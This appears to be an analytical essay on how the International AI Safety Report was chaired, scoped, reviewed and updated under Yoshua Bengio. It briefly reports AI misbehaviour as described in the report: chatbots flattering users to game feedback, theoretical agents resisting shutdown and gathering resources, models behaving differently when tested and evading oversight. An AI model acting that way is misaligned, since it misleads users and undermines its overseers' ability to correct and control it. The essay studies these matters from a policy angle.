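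In the same article, Kapoor complained about a shift towards arguments based on "speculation and existential risks". Yet he considered the report an important evidence-based overview and valued its experts' "wildly different opinions". His praise is some evidence that the report was not full of speculative arguments, since he had little reason to praise one that was. However, he had worked on the project, so his assessment is not entirely independent.

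The sceptics' presence makes a strong bias unlikely, but a mild one is still possible. Bengio chose them, and they could not block anything. Kapoor's doubts would have been most relevant to the section on loss of control, but he led a different one. The advisers to the first full edition also included Hinton and Stuart Russell, another prominent voice on extreme risk. Readers can't tell from a list of names whose comments changed the text. Bengio acknowledged to reporters that the experts disagreed about which scenarios to expect and about timing (Carrier Management, 2025).

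### LawZero and the UN panel

LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, complicates his position by giving him an institutional interest in the subject. Greater concern about loss of control would presumably bring more money for research on preventing it. LawZero's backers also include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which both fund work on existential risk, as well as the Gates Foundation. The money seems unlikely to have changed Bengio's views, since LawZero is a non-profit and he held them long before founding it. The 2026 edition discloses the connection by listing LawZero among his affiliations.

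The other complication concerns his independence from the British government. The UK AI Security Institute, which hosts the report's secretariat, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. The fund received more than 800 applications and supported 60 projects, including one at LawZero. Kahl puts that grant at up to £697,756 over 21 months. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported.

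A minister told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about which interests its members had declared or whether any had stood aside. The government has also declined to publish its assessment of conflicts of interest in the £720,000 Mila contract. Kahl notes that an unpublished safeguard may exist. Even so, the institute that organises the report now funds the chair's own research organisation. That is awkward for a report that relies on his independence, and publishing the declarations would take little effort.

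Bengio's UN role probably helps the report more than it hurts. In March 2026 he became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, together with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. A government that saw him as Britain's representative now has a reason to reconsider. But agreement between the report and the panel, such as a shared warning about loss of control, is now less convincing because they share a chair. Kahl raises the possibility that each institution appoints Bengio partly because the others have. The UK's 2023 statement had already described him as a member of another UN advisory board.

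The report could also suffer from controversies at the UN. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN panel had close links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Two months later, Kahl treated the panel as a good example of managing conflicts, because the UN assessed candidates' interests before nominating them. Ahmed's charge is against the panel, but critics could easily repeat it against the report because the two share a chair.

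### If someone else held the post

Bengio used his personal authority most clearly in his late note on o3 in the first full edition. He warned that the trends behind the results could have "profound implications for AI risks", and he mentioned cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. He added that there was no evidence yet of the model's real-world effects. Thirty governments could hardly have agreed on such a note in the few weeks available. The note is also written in the first person, so on those pages the report contains the chair's views despite its disclaimer.

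If a minister had appointed LeCun with the same powers, LeCun could have recruited writers who shared his doubts and asked them to cover loss of control in two paragraphs on disputed scenarios. He would have had more trouble shrinking the section on cyberattacks, because criminals and states already carry them out. Biological weapons would fall in between, since AI companies' own tests have raised concerns but there is no known attack. Loss of control has the least direct evidence, so its coverage depends most on who the chair is.

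This question may soon become practical, because Bengio's last documented term ended on 31 March 2026 and Kahl, writing in November, had found no renewal.

The report could depend less on one person without giving governments a veto. Two chairs could share the post, as at the UN panel, or a group of academics could hold it, as Pouget and colleagues proposed. Either arrangement would make a sudden change of direction less likely, but the chairs would have to agree with each other, which would bring back some of the pressure towards vague wording. An outside review would avoid that problem. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes how, in 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's own chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's whole process. Nobody seems to have commissioned a similar review for Bengio's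 report. A reviewer with access to the drafts could check whether the chair had biased the text.

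## The interim report of May 2024

The interim report was the first text Bengio produced with these powers. The UK government published it on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI summit in Seoul. Bengio's team had about six months to write it, so they had to decide early which kinds of AI to leave out.

### What counts as general-purpose AI

The definition of general-purpose AI in the interim report by Bengio starts with the difference between a model and a system. A model is the mathematical core, such as GPT-4. A system combines one or more models with other components to make something useful, such as the ChatGPT app. A model is general-purpose if it can handle a wide variety of tasks. A system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model, or on a specialised model that developers derived from one.

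The rule about derived models can lead to odd distinctions between similar tools. Suppose a company retrains a large language model to do nothing but rank job applicants. The tool has a single task, but it is in scope because it derives from a general-purpose model. If another company trains a ranking tool from scratch on old CVs, that tool is narrow AI and out of scope, even though an unfair rejection by either tool would look much the same to the applicant.

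The interim report also concentrates on AI "at least as capable as" the leading systems of the day, naming GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. Critics of the Bletchley summit had complained that the meaning of "frontier" kept changing, and naming three products fixed it for a few months. Setting a minimum level of capability also gives more weight to risks that grow as models improve, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

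A model can count as general-purpose even if its various tasks all lie within one field, such as structural biology. The report lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, as an example. But the chapter on risks treats some protein-design software as narrow AI, and both passages cite one of the same papers. So the boundary between general-purpose and narrow AI is unclear in the field most relevant to biological weapons. This made little practical difference, because the report discusses narrow biological tools anyway, on the grounds that general-purpose systems can operate them.

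General-purpose AI is also a much less demanding concept than artificial general intelligence, a possible future AI that equals people at nearly all mental tasks. Someone who thinks artificial general intelligence is a fantasy can still accept the report's scope. The UK government's press release blurred the line between general-purpose and narrow AI by including systems that "make automated decisions", which narrow AI has done for decades.

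### What the scope leaves out

The interim report's biggest exclusion is narrow AI, although it acknowledges that narrow AI can cause serious harm, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. The report also leaves out military uses, including lethal autonomous weapons, and says that "other fora" cover such topics but doesn't name any.

The interim report also doesn't assess AI's benefits. It doesn't discuss policy interventions at all, which goes a little further than the rule against recommending them.

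Bengio and his writers said they concentrated on general-purpose AI because they had little time, progress had been fastest there, and its risks were less studied and understood. They did not give protecting catastrophic-risk content as a reason.

Lack of time can't fully explain the scope. Bengio had more than six further months to prepare the full edition of January 2025, yet he kept essentially the same definition and still left some topics to other forums. The scope probably came more from the Bletchley summit, which focused on frontier AI and whose founding statement had asked for a narrow report. If the scope protected catastrophic-risk content, that was largely a side effect of how the UK had framed its summit.

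Limited research can be a reason either to cover a risk or to leave it out, and the interim report used it both ways. It justified a review of general-purpose AI on the grounds that poorly understood risks need one. But in the section on biology, the report did not assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks "due to insufficient scientific work". The same section cites research in which AI tools generated plausible new toxic molecules, so there was at least some work to discuss. There is no record of a government asking for this omission. As far as outsiders can tell, the scientists themselves made the clearest cut to catastrophic-risk content.

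### Thirteen risks in three categories

The scope restricts the kind of AI but not the kind of harm. In his blog post on the interim report, Bengio wrote that it "takes a broad view on AI safety", and the risks it covers bear him out:

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science |
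| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright |

The section on "dual-use science", meaning research that people can use for good or harm, is mostly about biological weapons. So three of the 13 headings cover catastrophic risks. The chapter on technical remedies is similarly broad, with separate sections on fairness and privacy.

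The scope therefore gave only weak protection against dilution. It excluded self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and probably avoided some bitter arguments about the weapons. But the report still covered jobs, copyright and unequal access to computing power, for governments that cared most about those subjects.

The aim of being comprehensive also helped keep catastrophic risks in the report. The writers acknowledged that some malicious uses might not be serious risks at present, but said they included them to give a comprehensive overview. A stricter standard of evidence would have put the coverage of biological weapons at risk long before the coverage of bias.

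### Loss of control beside bias

The three categories sort risks by how the harm arises. Malicious use involves someone who intends harm, malfunctions can cause harm that nobody intends, and systemic risks come from the widespread development and adoption of the technology. Because the categories don't take severity into account, loss of control is grouped with bias.

The first section under malfunctions describes lawyers who trusted GPT-4 after it scored well on a simulated bar exam. They faced professional consequences for its errors, including inaccurate citations. The second section covers systems that discriminate by race, gender, age or disability. The third covers scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm.

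This order lets a reader follow the argument from chatbots that flatter users to agents that resist shutdown without having to accept a separate theory of doom. AI systems sometimes "game" their objectives by achieving them in ways their developers did not intend. The interim report's example is chatbots that shift their stated views towards the user's because this earns better feedback. Mathematical models of idealised agents suggest that many would resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because all of these help with almost any goal. The report cautions that most of this research assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas real developers have substantial influence over what their systems pursue.

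This arrangement probably made loss of control harder to remove, because there was no separate chapter on extreme risks that an objector could ask to cut. It also made the worst outcomes harder to find. A minister who wanted to read about them had to look under two categories, and not many ministers would have known from the heading "dual use science risks" that it concerned weapons.

Loss of control also fits the malfunction category imperfectly. Among its possible causes, the report lists economic pressure to automate decisions, which isn't a malfunction, and people who want to build uncontrolled agents deliberately, which is closer to malicious use. A separate part of the chapter covers "cross-cutting risk factors" that contribute to several risks, such as developers' incentive to release products quickly.

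The interim report is cautious on all three catastrophic subjects. It describes broad agreement that the AI of early 2024 was not capable of causing a loss of control. Some experts considered such scenarios implausible, others likely, and a third group improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The report adds that even an irreversible loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

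The interim report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber operations. It also found no clear evidence that general-purpose AI helped malicious actors obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. Both findings are definite enough that later models could prove them out of date, so they don't read as if a committee had made them vague.

The UK government's web page summarising the interim report by Bengio leaves out some of its catastrophic-risk content. The highlights at the front of the report include AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The web page's takeaway on malicious use mentions disinformation, influence operations, fraud and scams, but not cyberattacks or biological weapons. The page does mention loss of control, in the same bullet point as labour market disruption. It describes its list as a selection,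 and there is no sign that anyone negotiated over it. But the UK had put misuse at the centre of its own summit, so even a sympathetic government can leave out this material when it shortens a report.

### The experts and the missing companies

Seventy-five experts contributed, including 32 panel nominees, 26 senior advisers and 16 members of the writing group. The advisers included Stuart Russell, who has warned about extreme risks for years, but also Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Five British organisations, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also gave support or comments.

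Bengio excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, a sensible precaution after complaints in 2023 that talk of frontier risks suited AI companies. But companies build the models, run many of the tests for dangerous capabilities and keep some of the results to themselves. The writers cited what companies had published. Pouget and colleagues listed as limitations that the writers had no way to use proprietary or classified data and that the public had no way to submit views.

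The missing data probably mattered most for catastrophic-risk content. An outside researcher can test a chatbot for bias with a few thousand prompts. Testing whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory takes far more money and access, and the interim report says existing studies had not done this. The companies didn't seem to resent being left out. Google DeepMind (2024) welcomed the interim report and looked forward to submitting evidence from its own research later that year.

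### Ireland's two objections

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland recorded two differing views and was the only panel member to have any printed. He was not hostile to the project, and had told the Business Post before publication (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*) that the report would offer policymakers a "broad" sweep of guidance on future regulation.

Seoighe objected first to the negative tone, though he acknowledged that the report describes the future as open. Its highlights begin with what well-governed AI could do for wellbeing and prosperity. But a review that covers risks and mostly skips benefits will sound gloomy however carefully it is worded, so his objection to the language was partly an objection to the scope.

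Seoighe's second objection was a list of requests for future editions. He wanted them to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulatory as well as technical approaches to reducing these risks. He also asked for material on human-rights assessments that take place before anyone develops or deploys a system, and called their absence "a significant omission".

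These requests are the clearest recorded pressure to widen the agenda, but Seoighe did not ask Bengio to cut anything on weapons or loss of control. The request about regulation also fit poorly with policy neutrality. A report can describe how regulations work without recommending any, but the interim report had avoided even describing them.

Ireland was a small country with no veto, but Seoighe got some of what he wanted. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he said he had relayed the views of Irish AI experts, who were particularly vocal about human rights. He said the team had addressed their objection in later versions, and that one of those experts, the AI ethicist Susan Leavy, had joined the core writing group. By then he was also defending the focus on risk, describing the job as asking "what can go wrong?"

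The other 31 nominees, including those from the United States and China, recorded no objection. The interim report therefore contains no nominee's objection to a specific passage on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

### What Bengio promised next

In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio wrote that the short deadline had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He wanted the contributing experts to choose the main improvements together, and he suggested that the next edition draw on more research, be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were, and reach more concise judgements. He also invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence.

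Bengio said he wanted the next edition to cover two systemic risks in more detail, the global AI divide and AI's effect on the environment. He made no similar promise about chemical weapons, which the writers had skipped, or about loss of control, on which he has campaigned. If he had wanted to tilt the report towards his own fears, he would have had little reason to choose these two subjects. His choice also shows that a chair, as well as governments, can push to widen an agenda. He did say that he would keep the trade-off between breadth and depth in mind.

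Bengio was confident that restricting the interim report to general-purpose AI had been right, but he admitted that AI is so varied that any subgroup is hard to define cleanly. He said the next edition, "whatever its scope", would explain in more detail which kinds of AI it covered. That wording left room to include narrow AI later.

### The systems already doing harm

Pouget and colleagues criticized the interim report's scope most directly. They pointed out that general-purpose systems are a small part of AI. The report omitted facial recognition and the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see online, both of which already have large effects on societies. They also noted that many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits as about its risks.

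Other critics made similar arguments about the wider debate, without discussing the interim report. An essay in Scientific American called the danger of human extinction imagined and said the real threat of AI was wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. A position paper from AlgorithmWatch objected to arguments that use large hypothetical numbers to draw attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions had called the Bletchley summit "a missed opportunity", partly because it excluded workers.

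In The Guardian's *Seoul Summit Showcases UK's Progress on Making Advanced AI Safe* (2024), Roeland Decorte of the AI Founders Association raised a similar concern from a business perspective, warning that the summit's discussions risked "focusing only on flashy large-scale models" that only the biggest companies could afford to build.

These complaints apply less to the interim report than its scope suggests. Its section on bias uses research on narrow AI as well as general-purpose AI, because the field has such a long history, and it cites racial bias in commercial facial recognition. Its section on disinformation notes that social media algorithms often favour engagement over accuracy. The report therefore mentions both of the technologies that Pouget and colleagues named, but only briefly. The section on bias does not discuss arrests that result from false facial recognition matches.

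AlgorithmWatch's point about large hypothetical numbers doesn't apply to the section on loss of control, which gives no probability or death toll. The report does cover deepfake pornography, one of the harms on Scientific American's list, and describes harm from such fake content as relatively well documented.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose Andrew Strait had attacked the term "frontier model" in 2023, was fairly positive about the report. Its interim director, Francine Bennett, told The Guardian that it was "great to see" the government and its safety institute moving towards a broader view of safety, and gave the report as an example. Her institute had helped with the report, so she was not completely impartial. But her praise for its breadth is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scope had confined it to catastrophes.

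Later research also supports a broad definition of safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed the mainly peer-reviewed literature and found that safety research extends well beyond existential risk, though it noted that this finding was not meant to diminish work on existential risk. Bengio's 13 headings fit this broad definition rather well.

The best argument for excluding narrow AI comes from Pouget and colleagues themselves. A wider scope would slow the work and create more opportunities for disagreement, and the UK and the United States might worry that other subjects were diluting the discussion of risk. Pouget and colleagues considered a limited scope an inevitable compromise for such a new and urgent project, and wanted a separate UN report to cover the rest. In the meantime, the interim report left narrow AI to other fora, which it did not name. That was reasonable for autonomous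 weapons, which governments had been discussing at the UN for years. It is much less clear who, if anyone, was reviewing the evidence on recommendation algorithms for thirty governments.

A different objection is that even a report on the right systems can be wrong about what makes them dangerous. A blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute argued that no field had ever made a technology safer by narrowing the expertise it drew on. The interim report's mixture of advisers partly answers this. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) extended the argument in response to the first full edition, which kept the three categories. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, its users and the organisation around it. For example, a model that passes every test can still do harm in a badly run hospital.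 The interim report defines a system as a set of components that includes a model, and by Dobbe's standard this definition is incomplete because it omits the people involved.

Bengio accepted part of this. In his blog post he called AI safety "socio-technical", and the interim report warns that tests often miss hazards because systems behave differently in different circumstances. The focus on technical remedies also follows partly from policy neutrality, because if a chapter on reducing risks avoids policy, it has mostly technical methods left to discuss.

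Dobbe also complained that the full edition did not explain how complete its list of risks was or how the risks were chosen. The interim report has the same gap. It explains at some length why it covers general-purpose AI, but not why it covers those 13 risks. A page on how Bengio and the panel chose them would have answered the complaint.

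## The first full report of January 2025

The pressure to broaden the report grew after the interim edition. Bengio had promised a broader report, Ireland had asked for one, and France was preparing an "AI Action Summit" with much more interest in opportunities than the Bletchley summit. In a joint foreword to the first full edition, the French and British ministers called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". A review limited to risks was a slightly awkward fit for the summit, but Bengio kept the limit. He left AI's benefits out of scope "although they are vast" and broadened the report's coverage of risks instead.

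### What Bengio added

The number of experts rose from 75 to 96, the writing group grew from 16 people to 29, and the OECD joined the advisory panel. The new writers included Emma Strubell, who is known for measuring how much energy AI models consume, and Nicole Wheeler, who works on biosecurity, so the recruitment helped catastrophic-risk content as well as the newer subjects. The new senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to change the economy much less than Hinton does.

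Coverage of the environment grew the most, from about a page in the interim report by Bengio to about eleven in the full edition, slightly more than loss of control received. The main finding is that AI's use of energy, water and raw materials has grown rapidly and shows no clear sign of slowing, even though computing has become more efficient.

The section on the AI divide grew from about one page to four. A few Western countries and China do most of the research and development on general-purpose AI, largely because poorer countries have much less access to the expensive computing power it needs. The International AI Safety Report warns that much of the world could become more dependent on these few countries.

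Bengio had not promised the new section on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can study such a model and find its flaws, but if the developer later discovers that the model helps people make weapons, nobody can recall the copies. The section therefore broadened the report and added to its catastrophic-risk content.

The full edition also revised the older material on weapons. It replaced the obscure heading "dual use science risks" with "biological and chemical attacks", which a minister could find in the table of contents. It filled the gap on chemical risks by covering AI's ability to help design new toxic compounds. On cyberattacks, it reported that researchers had built AI systems that could find and exploit some vulnerabilities on their own. It was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

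Bengio didn't have to choose between old and new subjects, because the main text more than doubled in length.

### Promises and requests

Bengio kept most of the promises in his 2024 note. Ireland's requests had more mixed results.

| Promise or request | From | The 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Draw on more research | Bengio | More than 1,100 numbered sources, up from about 860 |
| Be clearer about how convincing the evidence is | Bengio | More attention to gaps in the evidence |
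| Invite companies and civil society to contribute | Bengio | 14 companies and 19 other organisations reviewed the report |
| Cover the environment in more detail | Bengio | About eleven pages |
| Cover the AI divide in more detail | Bengio | Four pages, mainly on who develops AI |
| Use a less negative tone | Ireland | New passages on benefits and human choice |
| Assess effects on education and democracy | Ireland | A section on manipulating public opinion, none on education |
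| Cover regulatory approaches | Ireland | Some description of existing rules |
| Cover human-rights assessments | Ireland | No section of their own |

Bengio's promise about the AI divide was kept, but the subject changed. His note had described a divide that stops people from enjoying AI's benefits equally. The 2025 section, newly titled "Global AI R&D divide", is mainly about which countries can afford to build AI. A government whose citizens barely use AI might care more about the original subject. The report's scope probably limited what Bengio could do, since it would have been hard to cover unequal access to benefits that the report doesn't assess.

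Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, had complained about the gloomy tone, and his is the recorded objection that most clearly matches a later edit. The 2025 key findings end with a warning that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and a reminder that societies and governments will decide which path to take. An introductory page also states that AI is helpful most of the time. These additions could have satisfied Seoighe without removing any risk from the report.

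The response on human rights that Seoighe described to Silicon Republic is harder to find in the report. The section on risk assessment makes the related point that AI developers mostly test models after building them, while engineers in other industries analyse hazards before they finish a design. This covers the timing Seoighe wanted but is mostly about engineering. Seoighe had also said that Susan Leavy was in the core writing group, but the report lists her as a senior adviser, so she may have had less control over the drafting than he suggested.

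The International AI Safety Report describes how the EU's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers of risk. The report still doesn't discuss which policies would be appropriate, as Ireland's request seemed to require.

### Did the companies change anything?

Bengio had invited companies to submit evidence, but they took on a bigger role by reviewing the full edition. The list of industry reviewers includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, but not OpenAI, even though some of the edition's most important new evidence came from its models.

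The civil-society reviewers ranged from the Royal Society to policy groups in Israel, New Zealand and Türkiye. They also included the Carnegie Endowment, which had published criticisms of the interim process by Pouget and colleagues (2024) a few months earlier. The Australian government's page on this edition names four Australian organisations that contributed. That is a lot for one country out of 33 reviewers, and may be because some panel members were better than others at finding reviewers in their own countries.

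Industry and civil-society reviewers had some influence on the content of the edition by Bengio and colleagues, although the UK government, on its page for the edition, denies that industry had any. The government also says there that the chair and writers considered all the feedback and "included it where needed". In his foreword, Bengio credited the industry and civil-society reviewers with making the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been".

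It is much harder to connect a company to a particular sentence, because the published edition doesn't include the reviewers' comments. One candidate comes in the section on competitive pressure, where the writers explain why developers might cut corners on safety to get ahead. They then add that releasing risky models could damage a company's reputation, which may give it a stronger reason to invest in safety. A company might well have asked for that sentence, though it's also possible that an economist wrote it unprompted.

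The section on open-weight models could also show company influence, since Meta and Hugging Face favour open release and Anthropic keeps its models closed. The writers reported a broad consensus that people should judge open models by marginal risk, the standard that Sayash Kapoor argued for as leader of the section. This standard suits companies that release open models, but Kapoor's advocacy is enough to explain why it appears in the section.

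The International AI Safety Report still contains many passages that AI companies had little reason to like. It describes a possible "race to the bottom" on safety, says that companies typically lack strong incentives to give outside testers enough access, and calls companies' internal risk assessments insufficient for proper oversight. If the reviewers tried to remove this criticism, they mostly failed.

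Companies also have no obvious interest in weakening the catastrophic-risk content. If talk of frontier risks benefits them, as critics suspected in 2023, they might even want more about future weapons and less about copyright. The report kept its sections on copyright and market concentration.

Involving companies doesn't seem to have solved the problem of missing data. The full edition still describes a large gap between what developers know about their systems and what governments and outside researchers know, especially before release.

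### The evidence dilemma

The full edition includes an argument that its writers call the "evidence dilemma". It matters a lot for catastrophic risks, where the evidence is often thin:

1. AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, so some risks can emerge in leaps.
2. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting, and the more valuable preparation becomes.
3. While the evidence is incomplete, governments can't be sure whether the risk will emerge, or even whether it already has.
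4. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all.

The International AI Safety Report gives the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for good studies of the problem before changing its essay assignments would have received essays written by chatbots in the meantime. By the time the studies arrived, it would have been too late to prevent students from forming the habit.

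It is a good example because the leap happened, so readers don't have to accept a speculative scenario. But it is a mild one, because a school can recover by bringing back supervised exams, and waiting is most dangerous when the harm is irreversible. One case also isn't enough to estimate how many feared leaps will never happen.

The figures on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real software, better support the first step. The top score was 2% in October 2023, 26% when the interim report came out, and 42% by the time the writers finished the full edition. Government plans based on the 2% figure would have been badly out of date within months.

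This argument lets a policy-neutral report point out that waiting for proof is risky. The report describes what may follow from acting or waiting, and Bengio and his writers leave policymakers to choose "the appropriate level of prudence and caution". A minister can accept all four steps and still decide to wait, perhaps because early regulation would be expensive, but can't reasonably claim that waiting is the safe default.

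The interim report had invoked the precautionary principle at this point, which favours action. The dilemma is more neutral, though not perfectly balanced. A measure taken too early may be useless, while the harm from acting too late may be permanent. The summary of the dilemma omits that a premature rule could also do lasting damage, for example by protecting the few large companies that can afford to comply.

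The International AI Safety Report describes two kinds of framework that may make the choice easier. One kind requires specific precautions once new evidence of a risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The report doesn't recommend either, but a reader who accepts the dilemma will probably find both fairly attractive. Governments can also pay for better evidence while they decide, which costs little if the risk turns out to be small.

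The dilemma also makes catastrophic-risk content harder to cut. A panel member's most respectable argument against a section on loss of control was that the evidence was too weak. After January 2025, the member would have to answer a key finding that weak evidence is part of the problem.

The same reasoning, used carelessly, could justify including any imaginable disaster. The writers mostly avoided this by looking for early signs of a scenario, without which it would be much harder to justify giving it ten pages. On loss of control, they reported "modest further advancements" in abilities that AI would probably need for it, such as using computers autonomously, gaining unauthorised access to systems and evading human oversight.

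### The note on o3

After the report was written, early results showed that OpenAI's o3 had beaten every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. In a "Chair's note" at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought one of these results was out of reach.

Bengio explained why the results might be more than a single jump. The results suggested that developers could overcome some earlier limits through inference scaling, or giving a trained model more computing power to work on each problem. This is expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, which showed that costs could fall. R1 came out in January 2025, so he was still working on the note in the month of publication. He also wrote that AI might speed up AI development.

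Bengio had authority over the wording but left the risk chapters unchanged. Small marks beside several findings, including the evidence dilemma, direct readers to his note. As reasons for caution, he noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 would handle open-ended tasks and that the same abilities could help defend against misuse.

Bengio could add the note himself because the governments did not need to vote on the text. If they had needed to, they would probably have had to either delay the report or leave out the note.

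Writing the note this quickly meant relying on early results that OpenAI had chosen to share, and Bengio didn't say whether the panel had commented on the note. A less careful chair could use the same freedom to promote a weak result at the front of a report backed by thirty governments.

His warning about the pace of progress held up. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced the first Key Update in October 2025. Key Updates gave them a regular way to cover new developments, as the o3 note had done at the last minute.

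### No recorded dissent

The full edition has no section of differing views, although panel members still had the right to record an objection. The absence of such a section is therefore more informative than it would be in 2026.

Seoighe, the only recorded dissenter in 2024, seems to have been at least partly satisfied. The other members may have agreed with the text or decided that a footnote wasn't worth the trouble, and some may have accepted softer wording in private.

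Only the last possibility matters for dilution, and comparing the two editions partly tests it. The full edition keeps the interim report's main findings on loss of control, with one small change. The group of experts who considered the risk improbable but severe in the interim report now sees a "modest-likelihood" risk, which sounds slightly more worried.

The biology findings also became firmer. The interim report had found no clear evidence of an advantage over the internet, but the full edition describes experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One company, unnamed in the key findings, had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Most of this change is due to new evidence, but a panel determined to soften the section would presumably have resisted it.

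The comparison can't show what was in the drafts, which may have been firmer. Despite the missing section, the experts wrote in the introduction that they continued to disagree on several questions about the science, "minor and major". The text presents these disagreements throughout as the views of "some experts" and "others", so a reader can see the range of opinion but not which nominee holds which view.

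### How people received it

The report came out on 29 January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap chatbot had just shaken the AI industry and made it harder for other AI news to get attention. An Associated Press story in Carrier Management described the report as a rare case of cooperation between the United States and China despite their competition for supremacy in AI.

Some coverage was more alarming than the report. Free Malaysia Today put loss of control in its headline, even though the report describes such scenarios as hypothetical and beyond the abilities of existing AI. The headline suggests that the eleven pages on the environment didn't keep journalists from noticing the catastrophic-risk content.

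Kapoor, who worked on the project, came closest to accusing the report of alarmism when he complained about speculation. The full edition partly meets his standard of marginal risk, because its new biology experiments compared AI with people who had the internet. However, the experiments tested only written plans, and the writers noted that a real attempt would require substantially more resources and expertise.

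Seoighe sounded more comfortable with the full report than with the interim one. He told Silicon Republic that experts disagreed about whether a loss of control could come soon or was decades away. He also said AI couldn't keep growing exponentially at its current rate, because it would soon need more power than the planet can produce. He borrowed a comparison from Stuart Russell, saying AI was still at the stage of the Wright brothers, early enough for governments to set rules without stifling innovation.

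There seems to have been little public criticism of the report as too cautious, though the people most worried about AI could have made that complaint. The report sets out three views on the likelihood of loss of control without choosing between them, so a government that wants to do nothing can find an expert opinion to cite. Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the report in *AI #101*, an issue of his newsletter, with "If you want the information, it's all there." He takes the possibility that AI will kill everyone very seriously, so he would have had reason to object if the worst risks were missing. But the remark is one line in a list of contents, which is only weak evidence of what he thought.

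Dobbe wanted this edition to give a different account of safety. His criticism fits neither camp, because adding or removing pages on loss of control would not have satisfied him.

Others were more disappointed with the report's audience than with the report. The UK government had expected the findings to inform "crucial discussions" at the Paris summit. Knott wrote that this "didn't happen!" in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, his slides for a seminar at a New Zealand university. He evidently thought the report itself was worth presenting in detail, since he gave it 41 slides.

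## The 2025 updates, the February 2026 report and the missing US endorsement

Bengio improvised a late note to cover o3 in the first full edition, and later developments were bound to create the same problem. In October and November 2025 he published two Key Updates, each about 20 pages excluding references. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026. It covered fewer subjects than the first, and its advisory panel included one fewer country.

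### Two updates in six weeks

The main reason for an update was the spread of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. These models were new when the first full edition came out, but by October they had become "background infrastructure", Bengio and colleagues wrote in Transformer.

The First Key Update by Bengio reports that the best models of early 2024 correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts in over 100 fields. By August 2025 the best score was about 26%. The update also includes weaker results, such as the best AI agents completing only 30% of 175 workplace tasks in a simulation of a small software firm.

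Even the update contained an outdated figure by the time it was published. It put the best score on a test of real software repairs at just over 60%, but the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2025) noted in its press release, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, that the score had passed 70% since the writers finished the text.

Lighter review probably accounts for some of the time saved, although the expert panel still commented. The First Key Update thanks five researchers for their comments and lists no companies or civil-society groups as reviewers, while the full editions list dozens.

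The updates sped up the reporting less than their purpose suggests. The first appeared nearly nine months after the full edition, the second about six weeks later, and the next full edition ten weeks after that. Bengio called the first update a "bridge" to the next full edition, a fair description. But if a new model had surprised everyone in March 2025, readers would have waited until the autumn for an assessment from him and his writers.

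### What the updates covered

The First Key Update has five headings on risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, the labour market, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. Three are catastrophic-risk content. The update says it covers areas with significant new evidence. It left fake content, bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the AI divide for the full report, which dropped most of them.

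Catastrophic risks became more prominent as the text got shorter. The highlights at the front of the update cover safeguards against weapons misuse, models that behave differently when tested, and jobs, but not AI companions. The press release includes the first two but not jobs. In their Transformer article, Bengio and colleagues discussed weapons, cyberattacks and oversight under the heading on risks, and mentioned the labour market only as a caveat about AI's impact so far. Cyberattacks are the exception to this pattern, because they appear in the article but not in the highlights or the press release.

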